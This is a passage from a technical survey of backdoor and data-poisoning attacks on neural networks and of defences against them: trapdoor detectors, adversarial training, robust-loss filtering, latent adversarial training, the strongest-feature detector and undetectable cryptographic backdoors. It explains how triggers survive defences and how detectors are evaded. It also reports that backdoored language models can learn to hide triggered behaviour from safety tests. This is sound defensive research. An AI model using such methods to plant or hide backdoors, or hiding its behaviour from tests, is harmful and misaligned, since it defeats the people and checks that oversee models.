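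To check that the method didn't depend on their own expertise, Sun and colleagues asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge whether classifiers were poisoned. The five who used the new method were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who saw maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier. The groups were very small, and the method applies only to patch triggers.

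### Adversarial-example detectors applied to triggers

A defender can also screen the model's inputs instead of changing the model. Jin and colleagues tested four detectors designed for adversarial examples on four backdoored networks. One detector adds noise to the network's parameters and checks whether the prediction changes. Another predicts a label from each layer and checks whether the label changes suddenly between layers. The other two measure how an input's internal features differ from those of normal images with the same predicted label.

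Jin and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a malicious input as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were higher for triggered inputs than for adversarial examples in ten of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. One of the feature-based detectors improved most. On traffic signs, for example, it scored 0.80 on adversarial examples and 0.99 on triggered inputs. But when the trigger was a watermark spread across a face, the same detector scored 0.71, against 0.78 on adversarial examples. The parameter-noise method scored lower on triggered inputs for three of the four networks.

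The detector that follows predictions from layer to layer could hardly distinguish adversarial inputs from triggered ones. For both, the prediction was the original class in the early layers and switched to the wrong class in the later ones. This agrees with Mu and colleagues' claim that the two kinds of input behave alike inside a network.

Adversarial-example detectors that alter the input did not work against backdoors. Feature squeezing, for instance, reduces the number of colours or smooths the image and checks whether the model's answer changes. These alterations often destroy an adversarial perturbation but leave a backdoor trigger such as a white square intact.

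### Planting a feature to catch adversarial attacks

If adversarial search tends to find planted features, a defender could plant one as bait. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* with "trapdoors", which are backdoors added by the model's owner. They trained networks to associate each class with a different faint pattern, usually five small squares scattered across the image, and recorded the average activations each pattern produced. They then rejected any new input whose activations were too similar to the record for its predicted class.

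Six standard attacks found the planted trapdoors. On four datasets, including one with 1,283 faces, the defence detected at least 94% of adversarial examples while wrongly rejecting 5% of normal images. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most about one percentage point. These results strongly support the prediction that adversarial search finds planted features, at least when the attacker doesn't know about them. Shan and colleagues also proved that perturbations resembling a trapdoor will fool the network, but they note that this doesn't prove an attacker will always choose one.

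*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) presents an attack that avoids the trap. While the model still gives the right answer, each step makes the image more adversarial without making it more similar to the trapdoor. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the attack reduces that similarity instead. With changes limited to the original 8/255 per pixel, the basic defence detected none of the resulting images, even when it was allowed to reject 10% of normal ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the recorded activations. Ordinary attacks fall into the trap, so an attacker can run some and use the average of the activations they produce instead.

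Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random selection of neurons and by planting several trapdoors per class. In early tests on MNIST, the two measures together reduced the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks to below 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later defeated a version that included the random selection of neurons (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, 2021).

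Planting a trapdoor adds a weakness but doesn't necessarily remove the network's existing ones. In the three-number model with weights (1, 20, 4), for example, an attacker could ignore a trapdoor in x₃ and still change the answer through x₂.

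## Whether adversarial training protects against backdoors

Adversarial training may not teach a model to ignore a trigger, even though the trigger leaves an input's true label unchanged. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on adversarial examples removed backdoors from finished networks, but it used mostly images with correct labels and no trigger. A developer who trains a model from scratch on poisoned data has no such set of images, so adversarial training also reinforces the recorded labels of the poisoned examples.

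### Stickers that worked better after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one adversarially. They put a sticker in the bottom right corner of images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. This is the plain clean-label attack, without any step to make the images harder to recognise. The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 5%, and adversarial training allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

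| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

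Adversarial training defended against adversarial examples but made the backdoor attack far more effective. On ImageNet, an attack that had practically failed succeeded two-thirds of the time when the model was adversarially trained.

A rate of 5% is high for an attack that poisons a single class, since on CIFAR-10 it amounts to half the images in that class. (On ImageNet one class holds about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% can't refer to the whole training set there.) The effect persisted at a rate of 1%, where adversarial training raised the success rate from 8.4% to 52.6% on MNIST, from 15.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 20.8% on ImageNet. Adversarial training also helped the attacker when the sticker appeared in a random corner and, on the two smaller datasets, when the sticker was a single pixel.

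Weng and colleagues saw the same pattern with interval bound propagation, which trains a network to minimize a provable upper bound on its loss over the whole perturbation set. On MNIST, this training raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Some of their other results fit a simple trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness less well. Denoising layers, which filter noise out of a network's internal features, raised the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6% without adding any adversarial robustness. On MNIST, a network with both denoising layers and adversarial training classified 90.6% of digits under adversarial attack correctly, and the backdoor sticker worked only 20.8% of the time.

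### The trigger as a robust feature

Weng and colleagues explain the effect with Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. An adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, which include visible triggers. The adversarial attack used in training can reverse a faint texture by changing each pixel value by 8, but it can't erase a sticker whose pixels differ from the background by 100 or more. The sticker therefore still predicts the recorded label in the poisoned training set after every permitted change, while adversarial training removes many of the features that compete with it.

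The direct evidence for this explanation is limited to saliency maps for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture. These maps show how strongly each pixel influences a prediction, and those of the adversarially trained network agreed better with what a person would look at. A peer reviewer of the paper called the explanation too weak and complained that it rested on an image example. The maps show that the networks differ, but not that this difference makes the backdoor succeed.

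Weng and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with their own account. Their "channel" trigger sets the blue value of every pixel in a small region to zero. They consider this a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. Much of the conflict disappears if "robust" is defined by the perturbation set, as in Ilyas and colleagues' formula, rather than by what people notice. Removing the blue from a pixel can change its blue value by as much as 255, which a perturbation limited to 8 can't undo, so a feature can be robust in the formal sense even if it is inconspicuous to people.

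One useful side effect of adversarial training was that it made triggers easier to reconstruct from the finished network. When the trigger was a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack's success rate to 39.3% on an ordinary network and to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary network had learned the watermark from mislabeled images and the adversarially trained network from correctly labeled ones.

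### Other kinds of permitted change

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that these findings are incomplete because they depend on the size and type of the permitted perturbation. They varied both when training ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

With a per-pixel limit, they saw the trade-off at smaller limits. The success rate of a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger rose with the limit and was still about 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%, compared with roughly 95% after ordinary training.

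Spatial perturbations worked much better against the checkerboard. They bend the picture slightly by moving pixels instead of changing their values. Training on the worst permitted distortion reduced the checkerboard's success rate to 3.0% and kept clean accuracy at 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the bending breaks up the pattern, so the network stops relying on it to predict the target class.

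Training with the worst distortion protected better than training with random bending, which left the checkerboard with a success rate of 45.0% with about the same loss of accuracy. This is probably because a search for the most damaging distortion concentrates on whatever the network relies on, including the checkerboard, whereas random bending treats all parts of the picture alike.

Spatial training did little against a blended trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Per-pixel training had the opposite strengths, and a limit of only 4/255 cut the blended trigger's success from 98.5% to 4.6%. Either method worked against a third trigger, which slightly warped the image.

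A developer rarely knows what kind of trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial perturbations with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The table gives averages over seven triggers.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.41% | 97.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined | 81.60% | 2.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Ordinary | 75.89% | 97.85% |
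| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Combined | 56.18% | 5.46% |

None of the seven triggers succeeded more than 6% of the time on CIFAR-10, but a blended random pattern still reached 22.9% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell considerably, by 13 and 20 percentage points respectively. A developer with a set of clean images might prefer to use them to repair a finished network through neural attention distillation. On CIFAR-10, this left an average attack success rate of 7.8% but kept accuracy at 88.2%.

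An attacker who expects adversarial training could design the poisoned images to survive it. Gao and colleagues tried this by optimising the poisoned images against an adversarially trained network, and the success rate stayed below 3%. This is weak evidence that adversarial training stops such attacks, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against ordinary training, and the researchers attribute the low success to the difficulty of the optimisation. They tested the attack only against training with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, not against the combined method.

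### Why a small limit can leave the trigger intact

The three-number model shows how a classifier can pass adversarial training and keep its backdoor. Its clean inputs are (y, 0.1y, 0), and its ten poisoned examples are (−1, −0.1, 1) with the recorded label +1. Take the weights (1, 0, 2), which ignore the non-robust x₂. Every clean example then scores y, and every poisoned example scores −1 + 2 = +1. If an attacker may change each number by up to ε, the score can move by at most

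$$\varepsilon\,(|1| + |0| + |2|) = 3\varepsilon$$

For ε = 0.2, the score can change by at most 0.6, which is too little to change the sign of a score of size 1. The model therefore still predicts the recorded labels of all 100 examples under every permitted change, so adversarial training has no errors to correct. Setting x₃ to 1 still makes the model classify every negative input as positive, and adversarial training doesn't prevent this because the change is five times the limit.

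No linear classifier can tolerate a much larger limit. Let a = w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is the score of a clean positive example, and let N = |w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|. To withstand every permitted change, the classifier needs

$$a > \varepsilon N \quad \text{(clean examples)}, \qquad w_3 - a > \varepsilon N \quad \text{(poisoned examples)}$$

Adding the two conditions gives w₃ > 2εN, and adding the condition for clean examples once more gives a + w₃ > 3εN. Since a + w₃ can't be larger than N, ε must be below 1/3. This is true even if the classifier can add a constant to its score. If ε is 1/3 or more, some training examples stay vulnerable however long training continues, and the developer can see that in the loss. With clean data alone, the weights (1, 0, 0) would withstand any change smaller than 1.

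A nonlinear classifier can fit both the clean and poisoned examples under slightly larger perturbations, as long as ε is below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, a clean negative example and a poisoned one can both become (−1, −0.1, 0.5), and no classifier can give one input two labels. A linear classifier that still protects all the clean examples at ε = 1/2 has no working backdoor. Protecting them requires a > N/2 ≥ (a + w₃)/2, so w₃ < a, and a negative input with the trigger keeps a negative score.

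The same reasoning suggests why per-pixel training stopped the blended trigger so much sooner than the checkerboard. Suppose the trigger raises several unused numbers by c each, instead of raising one number by 1. The linear classifier then fails once the limit reaches

$$\frac{c}{c + 2}$$

however many numbers the trigger changes. This is 1/3 for c = 1 but less than 0.05 for c = 0.1. Small changes to every pixel can therefore counter a faint pattern spread across an image more easily than a few strongly altered pixels.

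The example doesn't explain two results. The first is that the checkerboard trigger fails when the limit is 16/255. A checkerboard changes its pixels by far more than that, so the failure must have some other cause. The network had lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy at that limit and may have learned less from all of its training data. The second result is the rise in backdoor success that Weng and colleagues found with correct labels. The example doesn't reproduce it because x₁ alone solves the task even under attack, and photographs have no such perfect feature. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got about half of the attacked images wrong, which left plenty of loss for a trigger to reduce.

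### Failed training as a warning

Manoj and Blum use this kind of failure to detect poisoning. They define the robust loss of a classifier h on a training set S as the share of examples for which at least one permitted trigger leads to an answer other than the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}(h, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\left[\max_{\text{patch} \in F} \mathbf{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\}\right]$$

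F is the set of permitted triggers, including the one that leaves the input unchanged. The term after the maximum is 1 if the answer differs from the recorded label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose F contains the attacker's trigger. Adding the trigger then makes a classifier with a working backdoor err on nearly every clean example outside the target class. A classifier without the backdoor disagrees with the false labels of the poisoned examples, so the learner has to accept one of these errors. If the lowest achievable robust loss is small, the resulting classifier resists the triggers in F, and with enough data it also resists them on new inputs. If the loss is large, the developer can reject the training set. By Theorem 14 in their paper, one of these two responses defeats the attacker with high probability.

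If the attacker in the three-number model can change only x₃, by up to 1, each of the 40 clean negative examples can become an exact copy of a poisoned example with the opposite label. The best classifier doesn't fit the labels of the ten poisoned examples, so its robust loss is 10%, whereas clean data would allow zero. The test wouldn't work if the attacker could change all three numbers by up to 1, because the attacker could move x₁ to the boundary between the classes, and zero robust loss would be impossible even on clean data.

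The theorem assumes that the learner knows a set of triggers, F, that includes the attacker's trigger. Applying a trigger in F must not change an input's true label. The learner must also be able to find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The VC dimension associated with that loss must be finite. Correctly labelled poison does not necessarily raise the robust loss, but if F contains the trigger, a low robust loss still means that the trigger seldom works.

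Manoj and Blum tried the procedure on MNIST. Their trigger was an X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and they used the same limit for adversarial training. These are the results for the target label 0:

| Poisoned share of the training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: error on unperturbed training images | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
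| Adversarial training: robust loss on training images | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Adversarial training: backdoor success | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary training: backdoor success | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under adversarial training, the error on unperturbed training images rose almost exactly in step with the share of poisoned images, which suggests that the networks learned the digits but not the false labels. Under ordinary training, this error stayed at 1% throughout and so did not reveal the poison. Even with adversarial training, a small amount of poison is hard to detect. When 5% of the images were poisoned, the robust loss was only four points higher than on clean data, and a developer would need to know the clean figure to notice the difference. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because networks can become reasonably robust on it, which makes the rise easier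 to see.

Weng and colleagues used the same limit on the same dataset and found that adversarial training made their trigger, a sticker, more effective. They used correct labels, but they also didn't restrict the trigger to changes that adversarial training permits.

### Filtering and robust learning

If poisoned examples interfere with robust training, a developer might try to delete them first. Manoj and Blum prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering them out of the training set and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems.

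Suppose an algorithm can find a subset of the training set that keeps almost all the clean examples and on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that subset then gives a classifier that resists permitted triggers on new inputs, if at most a third of the original set was poisoned. Conversely, if an algorithm can learn such a classifier even when a share 2α of its training set is poisoned, one can use it to build a filter for training sets with a poisoned share of α, as long as α is at most a sixth. The equivalence is only approximate partly because of this factor of two, which Manoj and Blum attribute to their method of proof.

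Both directions hold in the three-number model. The predictions of the classifier with weights (1, 0, 0) differ from the recorded labels on exactly the ten poisoned examples, so anyone who has this classifier can delete those examples. Conversely, anyone who deletes them first can obtain a robust classifier from the remaining 90.

This equivalence concerns what the data make possible, regardless of computing time. It extends to computing time only where the robust loss can be minimised efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers with suitable perturbation sets. Within the theory, a training method that resists backdoors without deleting any data has also solved most of the problem of filtering out the poisoned examples.

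### When the permitted changes include the trigger

Whether adversarial training protects a model against a backdoor depends mainly on whether the perturbation set covers the trigger, or enough of it to make clean and poisoned examples conflict. If it doesn't, adversarial training can help the attacker. Even if it does, the defense may fail, because training corrects only the weaknesses its search finds.

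*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the search will find the trigger. It reports that untargeted projected gradient descent easily fooled backdoored image networks but didn't favour the backdoor's target class, whereas Mu and colleagues had found that it did. According to the 2026 paper, the inputs that activate the backdoor are not close to most images, so an attack can find other errors first. Adversarial training might reach the backdoor after removing the easier weaknesses, but these attacks can't show whether it does because they were run on networks that had already been trained.

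A trigger can also survive adversarial training when it is a small perturbation. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, computed a universal perturbation towards the target class on a separate network, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and used it as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the trigger's success rate from 98.0% to 89.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 81.1% to 64.3% for a DenseNet-121.

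The adversarially trained ResNet-18 also classified 62.2% of images correctly under projected gradient descent, which is hard to reconcile with the trigger's success. If one change of at most 8/255 sends about 90% of the other classes' images to the target class, no more than about a fifth of all test images can be classified correctly under every change within that limit. Either the attack used to measure robustness had a tighter limit, or it failed to find a damaging perturbation that the attacker already had, namely the trigger. In the second case, adversarial training would have failed to protect the network even though the perturbation set included the trigger.

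Xu and colleagues also tested the trigger on transformers with up to about 300 million parameters, where it still worked at least 85% of the time after three kinds of fine-tuning. Those tests didn't include adversarial training.

### Language models

Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in every pixel, so adversarial training of a language model usually means searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived such training. In some cases the training taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so the unwanted behaviour no longer appeared in tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could still cause it.

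This could happen if the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. Training can then correct the model's responses to those prompts without changing its response to the trigger. Even though the backdoor remains, the model looks safer because fewer prompts activate it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoid the search for words by perturbing the model's internal activations. If f is the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations and g the part that turns activations into a response, they train the model to minimise

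$$L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

where y is the desired response and δ is a limited perturbation chosen to make an undesired response more likely. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. A suitable change to the activations may have much the same effect on the model as the trigger would.

They tested this on five language models with planted keyword triggers that led to harmful answers. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response to another, in this case the harmless one. A separate model scored the responses to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer responses higher scores. The table shows three of the five models.

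| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

Perturbing the activations helped in all five models, while preference training alone strengthened one of the backdoors. The removal wasn't always complete. With the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" in the prompt, the score rose only to about zero, compared with 3.95 without it. The defender also had to know roughly what harmful behaviour to look for. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

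## Detecting poisoned examples when triggers resemble ordinary features

A developer who has the training data can also try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Many filters treat these examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody knows the distribution of photographs, and that without it no test can, in general, separate planted features from natural ones.

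### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

Their argument has three premises:

1. A trigger is a feature. For any trigger there is a function that returns 1 for images containing it and 0 for all others, just as there is for cat ears.
2. Ordinary datasets contain rare features that occur mostly with one label.
3. In the training set, which is all the evidence a filter has, a planted feature can look exactly like a natural one of this kind.

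Suppose two developers have identical training sets in which a few hundred cats wear hats. In one case the owners dressed up their cats, and in the other an attacker added the hats. Any filter will produce the same result for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. A filter can do better only if its designer assumes something about clean data or about attackers.

Khaddaj and colleagues used a trigger close to an ordinary feature when they pasted hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then pushed the trained models towards predicting "cat". The edited pictures were only somewhat realistic, so a careful person might have spotted them, but a cat in a hat isn't in itself a sign of an attack.

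The tennis ball worked as a trigger on an ImageNet classifier without any poisoning. Earlier research found a similar natural trigger: adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

### When the clean distribution is known

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal result of this kind. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from another, P_b. The detector is given the training set and the exact P₀, which is far more information than a real developer has, but it isn't given P_b. The two distributions must differ by at least 1 − β in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

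If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above 0, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half, which is no better than guessing. If there are |X| possible examples, a detector that guarantees an error rate of at most α needs a number of training examples, N, that satisfies

$$N\,(N + c) \ge c\,(\beta|X| - 1), \qquad c = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

For images the size of MNIST's, with β = 1/2 and α = 1/4, N has to be more than 10⁹⁴³.

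A simple case shows why detection is hard. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly at random from a huge collection, and the attacker draws poisoned examples from a secret random subset of it. Any poisoned example could also have been a clean one. The only clue is that poisoned examples repeat slightly more often, and repeats stay rare until N approaches the square root of the subset's size.

If β is 0, the formula sets no limit. Someone who knew the clean distribution exactly could therefore, in principle, detect a trigger that never occurs in clean data, such as a particular red square, but nobody knows that distribution for photographs.

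The theorem is also a worst-case result. Its definition of an attack includes any sufficiently different distribution, whether or not training on it would produce a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, but they conclude that every detector relies on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not.

### Provenance and human judgement

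The two developers with identical data could tell their situations apart if they knew where the hats came from. A record of each image's origin and later changes would come from outside the dataset, so using it doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues' argument.

Such records are hard to keep for data from the web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of two very large image collections by buying expired domain names that the collections pointed to. A list of web addresses wouldn't have revealed that files had been replaced, but a digital fingerprint of each original file would have. Even a complete record shows only where an image came from and whether it has changed, not why someone published it.

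People can judge whether a feature is relevant to a label, but that doesn't establish whether an attacker planted it. A hat clearly doesn't make an animal a cat, and a developer who wants a model to ignore hats may not care who put them there. But many natural features are just as irrelevant, such as the metal tokens in chest X-rays, so irrelevance isn't evidence of poisoning. Conversely, people would call the tennis ball relevant, yet anyone can use it to manipulate the classifier.

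People also have to notice a feature before they can judge it. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators who inspected images from 16 attacks missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose content had changed but whose labels were still correct. The same study found that five defences that compare the training data with a supposedly clean reference set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

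SAGE instead uses a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset turns each image into a list of numbers. SAGE then labels each remaining training image as clean or poisoned by a vote of the verified images, weighted by their similarity to it. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three attacks that use no trigger. In every setting, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It was also the only method they tested that suppressed clean-label backdoors without discarding too much data.

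Verified examples therefore provide information that the unlabelled data lack. But to use them, someone must already have found a few examples of the attack, perhaps while investigating an incident.

### Four assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption can fail.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separable groups in a network's internal features. These methods have detected many attacks, but a backdoor can work without this separation, and researchers have built attacks that lack it.

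Other defences assume that the trigger has a limited shape or size. For example, trigger inversion looks for an unusually small pattern that changes the model's answers. A hat used as a trigger may not fit this assumption, because it can be large and its appearance can vary between pictures.

Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard based a third kind of defence on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This is reasonable when the labels are false, since an advertisement labelled "legitimate" doesn't help a filter recognise ordinary mail. But a correctly labelled picture of a bird can help a network recognise birds, even with a red square in the corner.

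The remaining assumption is that the clean data has features that are enough for good accuracy and appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. One defence divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If the winning label leads by more than 2k votes, k poisoned examples can't have changed the result, whatever the trigger looks like.

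This guarantee is attractive because it doesn't require finding any poison, but achieving it lowers accuracy. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 250 parts would leave each model with only 200 images. Many features that matter for accuracy are rare, and a model trained on so few images may never see them. Khaddaj and colleagues note that, to keep competitive accuracy, the method can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned examples.

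### The trigger as the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in equally many training examples.

The support of a feature is the set of training examples that contain it. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples from the support when exactly k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The margin is the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is then

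$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example with the feature helps the model fit the others. A new picture of a rare dog breed may help a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing grass makes little difference.

A working trigger has to be strong at some point, because the margin for the target label rises from a low g(0) with no poisoned examples to a high g(p) with all p of them. The average strength is therefore (g(p) − g(0))/p. In the three-number model, a poisoned example scores −3 when the trigger's weight is 0 and +1 when it is 4. If nine other poisoned examples are enough to raise the weight to 4, the average strength is 4/9, or about 0.44. With 900 it would be only about 0.004, so the argument gives less assurance when the attacker has planted many examples.

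**Estimating strength.** For each attack they studied, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, normally on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results they fitted a linear formula for every training example z, which predicts its margin from the examples in the random subset S′:

$$\text{margin on } z \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training on example $i$ helps the model with example $z$. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight when $z$ and $i$ are both in the feature's support, minus the average weight when $z$ is in the support and $i$ is not.

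A detector can use this without knowing the trigger, by searching for a group of examples that help one another more than usual. Because finding the best group exactly is too slow, the method starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as this improves the result. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, then removes the 10% of training examples that appear most consistently in the groups it finds.

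To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well estimated trigger strength separated the images they had poisoned from clean ones. It scored at least 0.97 in seven of eight settings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The score was only 0.61 in the eighth, where 5% of the images carried the trigger and a false label. A random half of that training set contains about 1,250 poisoned images. With that many, the networks learned the trigger so well that another example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data, the score rose to 0.99. A developer who didn't know which images were poisoned would have had a harder time noticing the problem and choosing a better subset size.

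In the first setting, 1.5% of the training images were poisoned and mislabelled. An undefended network classified 19.9% of triggered test images correctly. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on these images rose to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. The table compares accuracy on triggered images in three of the eight settings.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin, Sun and Rinard's method | Strongest feature |
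|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Correct labels, images made harder to recognise | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, images otherwise unchanged | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Jin, Sun and Rinard's method does about as well as the new detector in the first two rows but worse in the third, where the poisoned images are ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added. Such pictures should help a network classify clean images, so the method's assumption is doubtful in this case.

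Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each setting, even though each network needed only about 40 seconds. Repeating this with large models would take an enormous amount of computation.

The detector also discards many clean examples. In the first setting it removed 5,000 images, of which at most 750 were poisoned. It would remove as many from an unpoisoned dataset, because it ranks examples without testing whether the dataset was poisoned. The triggers in these experiments were black pixels, black squares and combinations of small patterns, so the results don't show that the method can detect triggers that are ordinary objects, such as hats.

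Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a natural feature could be stronger than the planted one. They argue that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, and that there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This changes the aim from finding what an attacker added to finding what most strongly controls the model. That may be more useful for security, but removing a strong natural feature can also remove information necessary for the model's task.

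### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the example of the two developers, the data contain no evidence of who added the hats. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a different obstacle, where evidence of a backdoor may exist but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

In one example, the attacker is a company that a bank pays to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

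One construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. Part of the input serves as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Creating a valid signature requires the secret key, so nobody without it can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This holds even for someone who can read the model's parameters, although that person might notice the added check.

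A second construction hides the backdoor from people who can inspect both the model and its training data. It applies to a network that adds up cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Normally the vectors $g_i$ are random, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws the vectors from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, the key. Adding the key to $x$ shifts every $g_i \cdot x$ by about one half plus a whole number. Because $\cos(2\pi(t + ½)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's output.

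Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a network on the client's data with the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They prove that no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the backdoor key by subtracting one from the other.

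The result also matters for adversarial attacks. Even if a training method of this kind reliably produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an attacker could use the construction to make a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from them but that has an adversarial example close to every input. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, these would require the key to find.

This proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer vectors stay fixed. Ordinary training changes all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive it. Their setting also differs from data poisoning because the attacker runs the training. They think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, citing spectral methods, but spectral signatures helped so little in the first row of the table above that this is weak support.

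*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a stronger reason to treat the two settings separately. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The training procedure is then a way to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many of them as the attacker used can run it and obtain a copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

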